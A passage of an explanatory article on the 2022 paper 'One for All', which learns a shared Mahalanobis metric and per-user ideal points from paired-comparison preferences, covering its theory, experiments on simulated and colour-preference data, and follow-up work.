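# "One for All": learning a shared metric and individual preferences from many users

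## The paper, its authors and the ideal-point model

*One for All: Simultaneous Metric and Preference Learning over Multiple Users* (2022) is a machine-learning paper by Gregory Canal, Blake Mason, Ramya Korlakai Vinayak and Robert Nowak on preference learning, the study of how to infer what people like from their choices. The authors use many people's answers to questions of the form "do you prefer item i or item j?" to simultaneously estimate a common measure of how similar the items are and the combination of features each person would like best.

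Mason was at Rice University, and the other three were at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Canal submitted the preprint on 7 July 2022, and the group presented the work as a poster that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Vinayak has since extended the model in work that requires fewer questions per person.

*One for All* is intended for recommender systems, the software that a streaming service or an online shop uses to decide what to show each customer. In the paper's set-up, the system has a catalogue of n items, each described by d numbers; for a film these might be its length, its year of release and its share of comedy. The numbers form the item's feature vector, a point in d-dimensional space. The system starts with all the feature vectors but no information about its N users. It gathers that information through paired comparisons, in which a user chooses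 between two items. A choice carries less information than an exact score, but people find it far easier to give, as Xu and Davenport observed in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (2020), the closest forerunner of *One for All*.

### Ideal points

Inferring people's tastes from their choices requires a model of how they choose. Canal and colleagues use one that the American psychologist Clyde Coombs published in 1950. In the memoir *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, his former student Amos Tversky (1992) traces the model's beginnings to the 1948–49 academic year at Harvard. The model represents each person as an ideal point u in the same space as the items. A person prefers one item to another exactly when the first is closer to u. The ideal point represents the item the person would like most, whether or not it exists.

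Tversky illustrates the model with an election in which three candidates stand at −1, 0 and 1 on a left–right line. A voter whose ideal point is −0.4 ranks the centre candidate first, then the left one, then the right one. A voter on the far left ranks the candidates in the opposite order to a voter on the far right. But no voter can rank the centre candidate last, because no point on the line is closer to both ends than to the middle. The model therefore allows wide disagreement but rules out some rankings, so data can contradict it.

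The ideal-point model suits qualities that people want in moderation, such as warmth in a room. A simpler model, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the scores, fails for these qualities because it implies that if some warmth is good, more is always better. Canal and colleagues add that once the system has a user's ideal point, u, it can rank items it never asked anyone about by their distance from u, as long as it has their features. They also say that software able to generate new items could make one exactly at u.

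Coombs's technique, which he called unfolding, inferred the positions of items from people's rankings of them. DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg (1987), in *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model*, used paired comparisons to map both consumer products and the consumers' ideal points. In *One for All*, the items' positions are given, and the unknowns are the ideal points and how to measure distance between positions.

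### A metric for the whole crowd

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance squares the difference in each feature and adds up the squares, but there is no particular reason why people should judge items that way. The result depends on the units, so recording the price of a shoe in cents instead of dollars makes price outweigh everything else. Even in sensible units, ordinary distance gives all features equal importance, while a thrifty buyer cares more about price than about colour. Xu and Davenport add that it doesn't let features interact. Their example is a buyer who would like a certain material in a $50 shoe but might want a different one if the shoe cost $200.

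A Mahalanobis metric deals with both faults. For two items with feature vectors x and y, it defines the squared distance as

(x − y)ᵀ M (x − y),

where M is a symmetric matrix with d rows and d columns. M must be positive semidefinite, which means that this expression never comes out negative. If M is the identity matrix, the result is ordinary distance. The entries on the diagonal of M set the weight of each feature, and the entries off the diagonal make features interact.

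As an example of the interaction, suppose there are two features and M has 1s on the diagonal and 0.5s off it. An item that differs from the ideal point by a in the first feature and b in the second then has squared distance a² + b² + ab. If the first feature is price, the second is material, and every shoe in the shop costs one unit more than the buyer's ideal, then a = 1. The closest shoe to the ideal has b = −0.5, so the buyer's best choice of material depends on the price. Under ordinary distance, the best choice would be b = 0 at any price.

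Canal and colleagues make a shared-metric assumption: a single matrix M serves all N users, who differ only in their ideal points. They argue that people often agree on which items are alike while differing in what they like. Two filmgoers can agree that a pair of horror films are similar, though one loves such films and the other avoids them. The authors call the assumption reasonable, citing work on perceived similarity that goes back to the 1960s, but they concede in an appendix to the preprint that individuals almost certainly differ. The paper relies on this assumption to reduce the number of questions each user needs to answer, since everyone's answers help to estimate the same M.

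However, users in this scheme never answer questions about similarity. M is the metric that best accounts for their preferences, and those preferences alone are not enough to conclude that M also describes how they perceive the items.

An example with two users and two items shows how the model works. M is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so squared differences in the first feature count four times as much as those in the second. The items are (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). The table gives the squared distance from each user's ideal point to each item.

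| Ideal point | Ordinary, to (1, 0) | Ordinary, to (0, 1.5) | Under M, to (1, 0) | Under M, to (0, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 2.25 | 4 | 2.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 4.25 |

Under ordinary distance, both users prefer the first item. Under M, the user at (0, 0) prefers the second item and the user at (1, 1) still prefers the first, so two users can share a metric and still disagree. Assuming the wrong metric can also distort the estimate of a person's taste. If people judge by M, the user at (0, 0) will choose the second item, and an analyst who assumes ordinary distance will wrongly conclude that this user's ideal point is somewhere else.

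### Making the equation linear

The system has to find M and all the ideal points together, and in the natural form of the equation these unknowns multiply each other. Take one user with ideal point u, and write x and y for the feature vectors of the two items on offer. The squared distance from u to x expands to

xᵀMx − 2uᵀMx + uᵀMu.

The expansion for y has the same last term, so that term cancels when one subtracts the second distance from the first. What remains is

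δ = xᵀMx − yᵀMy − 2uᵀM(x − y).

The user prefers x when δ is negative and y when it is positive. The trouble lies in the last term, which contains the product of u and M. Canal and colleagues get rid of the product by giving it a name of its own. They define the pseudo-ideal point

v = −2Mu,

and the equation becomes

δ = xᵀMx − yᵀMy + vᵀ(x − y).

The features still appear squared, but the features are known numbers. In the unknowns, M and v, the equation is linear. With the two items of the example it reads

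δ = M₁₁ − 2.25 M₂₂ + v₁ − 1.5 v₂,

where M₁₁ and M₂₂ are the diagonal entries of M, and v₁ and v₂ the two components of v. (The off-diagonal entry drops out because each item has a zero in one of its features.)

For the user at (1, 1), v = (−8, −2), so δ = 4 − 2.25 − 8 + 3 = −3.25, which matches the table's 1 − 4.25. Solving v = −2Mu for u recovers the ideal point (1, 1), since −8 / (−2 × 4) = 1 and −2 / (−2 × 1) = 1.

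This change of variable makes the learning problem much easier. If users could report δ itself, learning M and every v would mean solving a system of linear equations. Real users report only which item they prefer, so the authors look for the M and the v's that minimise a penalty based on the number and size of errors in predicting those answers. The search over M and u is non-convex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. With a suitable penalty, the search over M and v is convex, which guarantees that any solution better than its neighbours is also the best overall.

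The one limit on recovering u is that M may give no weight to some direction in feature space. A user's position along that direction then has no effect on any answer, so no amount of data can reveal it. In that case, many ideal points explain the same choices equally well, and the authors report the shortest vector among them.

### From one user to many

Before 2020, researchers mostly either took the metric as given and looked for a user's ideal point, or learned a metric from comparisons among items whose positions they knew. Mason and Nowak, with Lalit Jain, proved guarantees for a problem of the second kind in 2017. Xu and Davenport, both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, then learned the metric and the ideal point together for a single user.

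Xu and Davenport start from the fact that ordinary least squares would give u if M and the exact differences δ were known. They substitute that formula for u back into the equations, which leaves conditions that involve M and the distances but not u. A convex program then estimates M from the user's choices, and u follows. They call this single-step estimation. They also tried refining it by alternating minimization, which is what *One for All* cites them for. In this version, they hold u fixed and estimate M again, use the new M to recompute u, and repeat.

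In Xu and Davenport's simulations with 100 random items and error-free answers, the errors in both the metric and the ideal point shrank towards zero as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 500. With five features and between roughly 40 and 200 comparisons, alternation cut the error in the ideal point by up to nearly 60%, but it made little difference outside that range. They also used real data on applicants to a doctoral programme at their own university, treating the admissions decisions as one user's preferences. For 88 applicants whom the programme had scored, the method identified more than 90% of the top 22 using fewer than a fifth of the possible comparisons. On a second set of applicants, it placed the ideal grade average at 4.06, on a scale that ends at 4.0. Xu and Davenport reasonably interpret such values as a strong preference for the highest possible grade, but the example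 also shows that an ideal point can lie outside the range of possible items.

Canal and colleagues later compared both versions with their own program in the single-user case, using simulated data with ten features and a lot of noise. After 300 comparisons, their program predicted 79.1% of new answers correctly, against 76.2% for the alternating method and 73.1% for the single-step one. But the alternating method came closer to the true metric at every number of comparisons they tried. Their program's lead in prediction should also be discounted somewhat, because they set its constraints with knowledge of the true answer and ran the 2020 methods on default settings.

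Xu and Davenport could say when the ideal point is recoverable for a fixed metric, but they had no guarantee for learning the two jointly. They warned that the learned values might reflect chance variation in a small dataset. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, the reviewers dwelt on this lack of theory. One complained that the paper did not discuss how much data the method needs. Another asked whether several users with the same M would each have to make fewer choices, and whether that would speed up the search for their ideal points.

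*One for All* addresses both reviewers' points, though its authors may not have read the reviews. It extends the model to any number of users with a shared metric and gives what its authors describe as the first theoretical analysis of that problem. One part of the analysis covers users who report δ exactly, and establishes how many items and comparisons are needed to determine M and every ideal point, including in the single-user case that Xu and Davenport had studied. The rest covers noisy choices between two items. It bounds the error in predicting new answers and, under further assumptions about the noise, the errors in estimating M and the pseudo-ideal points. With enough users, the number of comparisons each must answer grows in proportion to d, whereas the number needed from a single user alone grows with d².

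## How many comparisons are needed to learn the metric and the ideal points

Canal and colleagues begin with idealised users who report δ itself, the exact difference between their squared distances to two items. They call this an unquantized comparison. Real users couldn't say that one film is 3.25 units closer to their ideal than another, but the idealised case gives a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed. An exact δ also reveals which item the user prefers, so if exact answers to a set of questions aren't enough to learn the metric and the ideal points, ordinary choices between the same items won't be either.

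### Counting the unknowns

Each unquantized comparison gives one linear equation in M and the user's pseudo-ideal point v. Because M is symmetric, it has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, and each of the N users adds the d components of a v. Finding all of these takes at least as many equations as unknowns, so the average user must answer at least

d + d(d + 1)/(2N)

comparisons. The first term is the cost of finding the user's own ideal point, and nobody else's answers can reduce it. The second is the user's share of the cost of finding the metric. This sharing is what the authors mean by amortization.

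| Features (d) | Users (N) | Minimum comparisons per user, on average | Minimum items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 65 | 66 |
| 10 | 10 | 15.5 | 66 |
| 10 | 55 | 11 | 66 |
| 768 | 1 | 296,064 | 296,065 |
| 768 | 768 | about 1,153 | 296,065 |
| 768 | 100,000 | about 771 | 296,065 |

With ten features, sharing the work among 55 users shortens each user's questionnaire from an evening to a few minutes. With 768 features, a common length for the vectors that neural networks produce from text and images, each of 100,000 users would still have to answer about 771 comparisons, because sharing removes the part of each user's work that grows as d² but not the part that grows as d.

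### Which questions to ask

Even with enough equations, the unknowns may not be determined if some equations follow from the others. Proposition 2.1 in *One for All* gives conditions that any set of questions must meet to determine M and every user's v. Each user must answer at least d comparisons, and the differences x − y between the compared items must include d linearly independent vectors. After removing every answer that follows from the same user's other answers, at least d(d + 1)/2 + dN answers must remain across all users. Finally, if a single person answered everybody's questions, the answers would have to determine M and that person's v. Otherwise, one could change M and add the same vector to every user's v without changing any of the answers.

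The last condition explains the table's final column. For one person's exact answers, the δ for A against C is the δ for A against B plus the δ for B against C, so with n items, at most n − 1 of that person's answers are independent. The person has d(d + 1)/2 + d unknowns, so n must be at least d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1. Adding users does not lower this minimum. Canal and colleagues acknowledge that collecting so many items could be difficult when d is large.

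Meeting all these conditions does not guarantee a unique solution. "One for All" gives a counterexample with two features, six items and three users who answer three questions each. That makes nine equations for nine unknowns, but the solution is not unique. Two of the users both compare items 1 and 3 and items 2 and 5. One of them also compares 5 with 6, and the other compares 2 with 6. The δ for 2 against 6 is the sum of the δs for 2 against 5 and 5 against 6, so these two users have in effect answered the same three questions. Each user's ideal point takes up two answers, which leaves one for the metric, and these users' remaining answers provide the same information about it.

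Proposition 2.2 describes question sets that avoid this. Each user gets d personal questions, and the users divide a common pool of d(d + 1)/2 questions among themselves. When any user's personal questions are listed first, followed by the whole pool in an order that is the same for every user, each question must include at least one item that hasn't appeared earlier in the list. If the items' features are also drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the equations have exactly one solution with probability 1.

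"One for All" gives a construction that achieves both the minimum number of comparisons and the minimum number of items. For ten features and 55 users, it uses 66 items, numbered 1 to 66. Every user compares 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on up to 10 with 11. Each user also compares a different one of the 55 remaining neighbouring pairs, which makes 11 comparisons per user.

*Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) later replaced the random features with a condition one can check for a given set of items. When this condition holds, d(d + 1)/2 users can determine the metric with d + 1 well-chosen comparisons each. With d or fewer comparisons each, the answers generally provide no information about the metric.

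In practice, a system would probably pick pairs at random. For one user, Canal and colleagues prove that random pairs suffice if the numbers of items and comparisons increase by a constant factor. With ten features, their formulas call for 107 items instead of 66. The user then needs at most about 76 random comparisons on average, compared with the minimum of 65, and 415 are enough with at least 95% probability. For several users, they only conjecture a similar result. Their proposed proof depends on a looser version of Proposition 2.2 that seems to hold in simulations but remains unproved.

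### Predicting ordinary choices

Ordinary choices do not reveal δ and are sometimes inconsistent, so Canal and colleagues fit M and the v's with a convex program instead of solving equations. The data are mN answers, an average of m per user, and each answer comes from a random user about a random pair of items. Let s be −1 if the user chose x and 1 if the user chose y. The product sδ is then positive whenever the model predicts the answer correctly. The program finds the M and the v's that minimise the average of

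ℓ( s (xᵀMx − yᵀMy + vᵀ(x − y)) ),

where ℓ is a convex penalty such as the logistic loss, ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). The logistic loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and grows with the confidence of a wrong one.

M must be positive semidefinite. The program also caps the size of M (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and the length of each v, because otherwise it could fit the noise in a small dataset. It caps the size of every δ as well, for technical reasons, but the experiments in "One for All" omit this cap.

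Theorem 3.1 bounds the excess risk, which is the average penalty on new answers minus the average penalty of the best M and v's within the same caps. If no feature vector is longer than 1, then with high probability the excess risk is at most of order

√( (λ_M² + Nλ_v²) log(d² + d + 1) / (mN) ),

where λ_M is the cap on M and λ_v the cap on each v. To convert this into a number of comparisons, the authors suppose that a typical entry of M or v is about 1 in size, which makes λ_M = d and λ_v = √d. Apart from the logarithm, the bound becomes

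√( (d + d²/N) / m ).

m must therefore grow in proportion to d + d²/N to hold the excess risk at a given level. This matches the pattern in the count of unknowns and is of order d once N is at least of order d. The proof bounds how well the model could fit answers decided by coin flips. If the model could not fit many coin flips well, a good fit to the same number of real answers is unlikely to be luck.

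The theorem is more useful for showing how the number of answers needed grows than for choosing how many questions to ask. For ten users, ten features and the logistic loss, the leading term of the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 2.4 million answers per user. For comparison, a model that always assigns each item a 50% chance of being preferred has a risk of 0.69. The paper's simulations, also with ten users and ten features, use at most 300 answers per user.

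Theorem 3.1 holds regardless of how users decide, even if they have no ideal points or do not share a metric, though the best available model might then predict badly. It applies only to new answers from the same users about the same items, but it requires no minimum number of items. With ten features and 50 items, a system could learn to predict choices among those 50, even though exact answers cannot determine M.

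### When only a few directions matter

People may judge items by far fewer than d qualities. If the metric depends on only r directions of feature space, M has rank r and takes roughly dr numbers to describe. Each user's v = −2Mu is a combination of those same directions, so it takes only r more numbers once they are known. Since all N users share M, we might hope that about r + dr/N comparisons per user are enough.

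Limiting the rank directly would make the search non-convex, so the usual substitute is to cap the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main directions. A matrix of rank r has only r singular values above zero, and capping the sum favours matrices with few nonzero singular values.

Canal and colleagues cap the nuclear norm of the wide matrix [M v₁ … v_N], which places M and all the v's side by side. If they capped only M, the v's could point outside the r directions. Suppose M gives weight to price and none to colour. A v with a colour component would then mean that the user prefers, for example, redder items without limit, which no ideal point could produce. In the true model the wide matrix has the same rank as M, so capping its nuclear norm pushes M and the v's towards the same few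 directions.

Theorem 3.3 bounds the excess risk of this program for any number of users. Corollary 3.3.1 applies the bound to items and ideal points scattered evenly in all directions, with a metric that weights r directions equally. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the excess risk is then of order √((r + dr/N)/m), so each user needs to answer only order r comparisons. However, the proof requires order d² users, or about 590,000 for 768 features.

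The requirement arises because a term of order 1/√N in the bound must be no larger than another term of order 1/d. The authors think this requirement is an artifact of their analysis and that order d users should be enough. With N = d, the theorem as proved gives about r√d comparisons per user. That still improves on order d when r is well below √d, which is about 28 for 768 features.

A low-rank metric might also require fewer items. Canal and colleagues conjecture that order dr items would be enough, which for 768 features and r = 10 means thousands instead of hundreds of thousands. Similarity questions, such as "is item i more like j or k?", can recover a low-rank metric from only order r items, so Canal and colleagues suggest asking some of these too. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025), which also covers nonlinear metrics, gives guarantees that do not require more items than features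 if the aim is only to predict answers to similarity questions.

### Recovering the true metric

A model can predict well and still have the wrong M. Suppose two features are almost copies of each other, such as a film's running time and its number of frames. Moving weight from one to the other barely changes the distances, so very different matrices predict the same choices. This matters to a psychologist who wants to know which features people care about, but not to a shop that only wants to rank its stock.

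Without mistakes, yes-or-no answers also don't determine the scale of M. Doubling M while keeping the ideal points fixed doubles every δ but changes no signs, so a user who never makes a mistake gives the same answers. Mistakes can reveal the scale if their frequency depends on δ in a known way. Theorem 4.1 therefore assumes a known link function f, such that the user chooses x with probability f(−δ). The function must be strictly increasing and satisfy f(−z) = 1 − f(z), as the logistic function f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) does.

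Under the logistic link, a user with δ = −3.25 chooses x 96.3% of the time. Doubling M would raise this to 99.8%, so M and 2M predict different error rates. But the estimated scale of M depends on the assumed link. If the true link is twice as steep as the assumed one, the estimate will tend to be twice the true M, although the ideal points and rankings will be unaffected.

The same kind of model appears in earlier work on similarity questions by Jain, Mason and Nowak, in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*. Canal and colleagues use −log f as the penalty, so their program picks the M and the v's that make the observed answers most probable. The guarantee of Theorem 4.1 has the form

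The errors in M and the v's satisfy (σ²/n) × (squared error in M + average squared error in the v's) ≤ (1/C²) × (terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/√(mN)).

It requires at least d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1 items, the same minimum as for exact answers. C is the smallest slope of f over the permitted range of δ, and σ is the smallest singular value of a matrix built from the items' features and the products of those features. The proof shows that a low excess risk forces the estimated δ's to be close to the true ones, and how close depends on C. It then uses σ, which measures how much the δ's must change when M and the v's change, to bound the errors in M and the v's.

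The guarantee can be weak because 1/C² can be large and because the error bound shrinks slowly. For the logistic link, 1/C² is about 26 if every δ lies between −1 and 1, but about 23,000 if the range is −5 to 5. It is larger for the wider range because extreme values of δ take a great many answers to tell apart. A user with δ = −5 chooses x 99.3% of the time, and one with δ = −6 chooses it 99.8% of the time. The bound on the squared error shrinks only as 1/√(mN), so halving the bound on the error itself takes 16 times as many answers.

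With random features, σ is above zero with probability 1, so the errors shrink towards zero as answers accumulate. But "One for All" leaves for future work how σ depends on d and n, so the theorem does not establish how many comparisons recovery takes as d grows. The factor σ²/n cannot stay constant as d grows, because the smallest squared singular value is at most the average one. With feature vectors no longer than 1, this caps the factor at 2/(d(d + 1)/2 + d), which is 0.03 for ten features and 0.000007 for 768. Near-duplicate features would push it lower. The finding that order d comparisons per user are enough therefore applies only to prediction.

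For similarity questions, Jain and colleagues found that the corresponding factor is about 1/d² when the items are spread evenly in all directions, so their theorem then bounds the average squared error per entry of the matrix. For preferences, Wang and colleagues showed that one can choose the questions so that their version of the factor stays above a fixed level no matter how many comparisons each user makes. The squared error in M is then of order √((d + d²/N)/m). But by the same averaging argument, the fixed level must fall as d grows, so this rate understates the effect of d.

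Theorem 4.1 also bounds the errors in the v's rather than in the ideal points. Recovering u from v means dividing by the weights in M, which magnifies errors along any direction with little weight. If M is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.01, an error of 0.1 in each component of v moves the ideal point by 0.0125 along the first feature and by 5 along the second.

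## Experiments, and how well the shared-metric assumption holds

Canal and colleagues tested their programs on simulated users and on a survey of colour preferences. The simulated users share a metric by construction, so only the survey can show whether real people do.

### Simulated users

In each simulation, ten users chose between pairs of items from a set of 100, each with ten features. The authors drew the items and the users' ideal points from the same normal distribution. In the main setting the true metric had rank 1, so every choice depended only on where the two items and the user's ideal point lay along a single line through feature space. Each user answered up to 300 random comparisons for training and another 300 for testing, and the authors averaged the results over 30 repetitions.

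The answers followed a logistic link at two levels of noise. If a user's squared distances to the two items differed by 1, the user chose the closer item 73% of the time at the higher noise level and 98% at the lower one. The main results come from the higher noise level.

All the methods require M to be positive semidefinite, and they differ mainly in what else they cap.

| Method | What it caps |
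|---|---|
| Joint nuclear norm | The nuclear norm of M and all the v's side by side |
| Split nuclear norm | The nuclear norm of M and, separately, that of the v's side by side |
| Metric-only nuclear norm | The nuclear norm of M and the length of each v |
| Full-rank program | The size of M and the length of each v |
| No caps | Nothing |
| Separate users | The joint nuclear norm, for one user at a time |

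The joint method predicted the test answers best, with the split method close behind. Treating the users separately gave the worst predictions, as expected when users share a metric. The metric-only method, which lets the v's lie off the line that M depends on, estimated the ideal points much worse. Its estimate of M was slightly more accurate than the joint method's with many comparisons, but less accurate with few. The differences between the methods were smaller when there was less noise.

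Canal and colleagues then repeated the simulations with a full-rank metric. The full-rank program should suit this case best, yet the joint nuclear norm again gave the best predictions. They call this surprising and do not explain it. Part of the reason is probably that they built the metric, M, by multiplying a matrix of random numbers by its own transpose, which produces very uneven weights. With ten features, the five strongest directions typically carry about nine-tenths of the total weight, so the metric is close to low rank.

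The other is that they set the caps using the true M and ideal points, making each cap as tight as it could be without excluding the true values. For the joint method, this gives a single cap that fits exactly. The full-rank program instead caps every v at the length of the longest true one, which is too loose for the other nine users. A real system would have to choose its caps without knowing the true values, for instance by checking predictions on answers it had set aside, and would probably do somewhat worse than any of these methods did.

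Ten users is also far fewer than the order d² that the low-rank guarantee assumes (roughly 100 for ten features). The joint method's success is therefore mild evidence for the authors' belief that order d users are enough. But they never varied the number of users or features, so the simulations do not test the paper's central prediction that the comparisons needed per user fall as the number of users grows, then level off at order d.

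Predicting answers was much easier than recovering the metric. In the single-user experiment against Xu and Davenport's methods, the program predicted 72.0% of test answers correctly after 50 comparisons, but its error in M was 113% of the size of the true matrix. A matrix of zeros would have been closer. After 300 comparisons the error was still 70%.

To keep small weights in M from magnifying the errors in v, the authors estimated the ideal points with the formula

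u = −2(4M² + αI)⁻¹Mv,

where I is the identity matrix and α is a positive number, which they set to 10 from the known spread of the ideal points. If α were zero and M had full rank, this would be the exact solution of v = −2Mu. With α = 10, an error of 0.1 in v on a feature with a weight of 0.01 moves the ideal point by only 0.0002, instead of 5. The price is that the formula places the user close to zero on that feature, wherever the user really stands.

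### Colour preferences

"One for All" also uses real answers, which Palmer and Schloss collected for a 2010 study of colour preference. Each of 48 respondents judged every pair of 37 colours twice, once in each order, giving 1,332 answers per person. The features are the three coordinates of CIELAB, a standard colour space: lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow. Its designers wanted equal distances in the space to correspond to equally visible differences, so M should be close to the identity if people chose colours by how similar they look to a favourite one.

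"One for All" used 300 randomly chosen answers from each respondent for training and the other 1,032 for testing, and repeated this 30 times. It used the full-rank program because a low-rank metric would have helped little with only three features. The true parameters were unknown, so the caps were based on the guess that M is the identity, which makes this a more realistic test than the simulations.

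Learning M from the answers gave markedly better predictions than fixing it at the identity. "One for All" concludes that people perceive colour uniformly in this space but do not prefer it uniformly. Part of the improvement may instead come from learning M's overall scale, which is also fixed when M is the identity. The scale matters because the penalty, the hinge loss ℓ(z) = max(0, 1 − z), depends on the size of δ as well as its sign. A fairer baseline would have kept the three weights equal and learned their common value.

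The metric that best predicted colour preferences was not the one that describes how alike colours look. If the paper's conclusion is right, it weakens the case for a shared metric, which rests on people's agreement about which items are alike. People could agree completely about how alike colours look and still differ in the metric that best predicts their preferences.

Lightness dominated the learned metric. Canal and colleagues take this to mean that people's preferences depend most strongly on lightness, and they note that this agrees with Palmer and Schloss's findings. But a large weight on lightness in M means only that liking falls off steeply on both sides of a person's best lightness. A feature can matter a great deal to people's choices and still have little weight in M. For example, if everybody simply preferred the bluer of any two colours, the v's alone could account for that,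 and M might give the blue–yellow feature hardly any weight.

### One metric or 48

The most direct test of the assumption compares the shared metric with 48 separate ones, each learned from one respondent's answers. The shared metric predicted slightly better with fewer than about 20 pairs per person, but the separate metrics predicted better with many pairs.

The number of unknowns explains the first half of this result. With three features, M has six independent entries and v has three, so a separate model for each person has nine unknowns. Sharing M among 48 people reduces this to 3 + 6/48, or about 3.1 per person. Someone who has answered ten questions has given only one more answer than a separate model has unknowns, so using the other 47 people's answers to estimate M helps. After 300 questions, a separate model has about 33 answers per unknown, so sharing M helps very little.

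For this reason, Canal and colleagues say the success of the separate metrics is to be expected. But the count explains only why the separate metrics catch up with the shared one. If all 48 respondents had the same M, the shared model would be correct and have fewer unknowns to estimate, so it should stay level or slightly ahead however many answers were collected. It fell behind, which suggests that the respondents' metrics differ.

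Other factors may explain some of the gap. People may differ in how consistently they answer. The hinge loss penalizes a confident wrong prediction more than a less confident one, so the best model of an inconsistent respondent has a small M and a small v. Only a separate metric can shrink to fit that person. The random split may also have slightly helped the more flexible models. Respondents judged every pair twice, once in each order, so for more than a fifth of the test answers, the same person's other answer about that pair was in the training set. The 30 repetitions reshuffle the answers of the same 48 people, so they don't measure how much the result would vary with a different group.

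Even if people's metrics differ, a shared one can still be the better choice when answers are scarce. Personal metrics became better than the shared one early in the colour study because three features leave little to learn. With hundreds of features, nobody will answer enough questions to estimate a personal metric well, so the practical choice is between a slightly wrong shared metric, a very badly estimated personal one, and a compromise such as the mixture models Vinayak later worked on.

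### Who bears the cost of a wrong metric

In an appendix, Canal and colleagues write that the most immediate question about their model is whether all users share a metric. They expect this assumption to fail in many recommender systems, because users fall into groups with different tastes. The learned metric may then fit the majority, or it may miss some aspect of everyone's preferences.

Average accuracy can hide poor predictions for a minority of users. Suppose a shop's model predicts 90% of choices correctly for nine-tenths of its customers and does no better than a coin flip for the rest. Its average accuracy is still 86%. The authors therefore recommend checking the worst-case accuracy for any user or subgroup before using such a model. They note that a poor film recommendation is merely inconvenient, while a poor medical recommendation could harm a patient who differs from the majority.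 Their colour study reports only averages over the respondents, though it had 1,032 test answers from each person, which was ample data for this check.

The items can also be people. "One for All" gives the example of an admissions committee, where the members are the users and the applicants are the items. If most members share an implicit bias, the common metric may absorb it and pass it on to the rankings. But people can inspect a single metric for the whole committee, and the authors hope this would help to expose and correct the bias.

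This hope is only partly justified, for the same reason that a low weight on blue–yellow would not prove that people are indifferent to it. If all the members favoured applicants from richer families, and the richer the better, the v's could capture that preference almost entirely. An auditor would have to examine the v's as well as M.

Fitting a separate metric for each person would avoid the need for a shared one, but "One for All" argues that this takes many more comparisons per user. That argument is strong for a streaming service with hundreds of features, but weak for a committee that scores applicants on four. Four features make only 14 unknowns per member, and a member who reads dozens of applications could supply enough comparisons. However, separate metrics would not remove a bias that every member holds, because each member's metric would include it.

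### When a linear metric is too rigid

A Mahalanobis metric may be too simple even for one person. It treats a $10 difference between two cheap pairs of shoes the same as a $10 difference between two expensive ones. Combined with a single ideal point, it also cannot describe someone who likes tea hot or iced but not lukewarm.

Canal and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest describing the items with more features. For the tea, suppose t is the temperature, with −1 for iced, 0 for lukewarm and 1 for hot, and t² is added as a second feature. If the metric gives weight only to t² and the ideal value is 1, hot and iced tea are both at distance 0 from the ideal, and lukewarm tea is at distance 1. But adding features also increases the minimum number of items, from 66 for 10 features to 231 for 20. Canal and colleagues note that more users can share the extra comparisons, but the catalogue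 is usually fixed, and a shop cannot create new products just to learn the metric.

Their other suggestion is to extend the model to a Hilbert space, a generalisation of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions. Morteza (2025) does this in *Representer Theorems for Metric and Preference Learning*. The method maps each item into such a space and learns a metric and an ideal point there. A linear metric in the larger space can be curved in the original features, just as the metric on t² is for tea. Nobody has to choose the extra features by hand, because a function called a kernel computes the inner product of any two mapped items directly from their original features.

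A metric and an ideal point in an infinite-dimensional space have infinitely many components, which no computer can search. A representer theorem solves this problem by showing that the best solution is always a combination of finitely many terms built from the items in the data. Such theorems depend on how one penalises complicated solutions. Morteza obtains one for learning the metric and the ideal point together by using a norm that comes from the structure of the task.

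On real-world benchmarks for inferring rankings, the resulting algorithm was competitive with strong alternatives, beat them on several datasets, and did significantly better than plain ideal-point methods. These results support the objection that the simple model is too rigid, but they aren't evidence about the shared metric, because the method learns only one ideal point.

A more flexible metric would also be harder to learn separately for each person. With 100 items, a metric in the larger space can have up to 5,050 separate entries that affect the distances between them, compared with 55 for a linear metric on ten features. Penalizing complexity reduces the number of answers needed, but learning a flexible metric for each person would still usually take far more answers than learning a linear one.

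## Later work that asks fewer comparisons of each user

Even with a shared metric, each user must answer about d comparisons, which is too many when d is in the hundreds. Vinayak and her later co-authors have looked for structure that would reduce this number, first in the items and then in the users.

### Why more users are not enough

Wang and colleagues found that d or fewer comparisons per user generally provide no information about the metric, even with infinitely many users who report δ exactly. For almost any set of items, every positive definite M (every metric that gives some weight to every direction) fits the answers perfectly.

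The proof deals with one user at a time. Take any wrong metric M′. To explain the user's answers, M′ needs a pseudo-ideal point v′ that satisfies

(x − y)ᵀv′ = δ − xᵀM′x + yᵀM′y

for every pair x and y that the user compared. These are at most d linear equations for the d components of v′, and unless the items line up in some special way, they have a solution. Each user has a separate v, so one can do the same for everybody. A new user brings new answers, but also enough new unknowns to absorb them.

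An example with one feature shows the problem. The items are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Ann compares 0 with 1 and reports δ = −3, and Ben compares 0 with 2 and reports δ = −8. If M = 1, both have their ideal point at −1. If M = 5, Ann's is at 0.2 and Ben's is at 0.6. Every other positive M also fits both reports exactly, with its own pair of ideal points. A second comparison from either user would determine M and therefore both ideal points.

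### Items that fall into groups

Real items often fall into groups whose feature vectors lie in or near a low-dimensional subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. For example, films of one genre might differ from each other in only a few respects. Wang and colleagues use such groups to split the problem into smaller ones.

In the first stage, users compare only items from the same subspace, which has s dimensions. A user's ideal point may lie outside it, but there is provably a point inside it that would produce exactly the same answers. The 2022 problem therefore recurs in each subspace with s features instead of d, and s + 1 comparisons per user can be enough. The solution gives the distances between items in that subspace.

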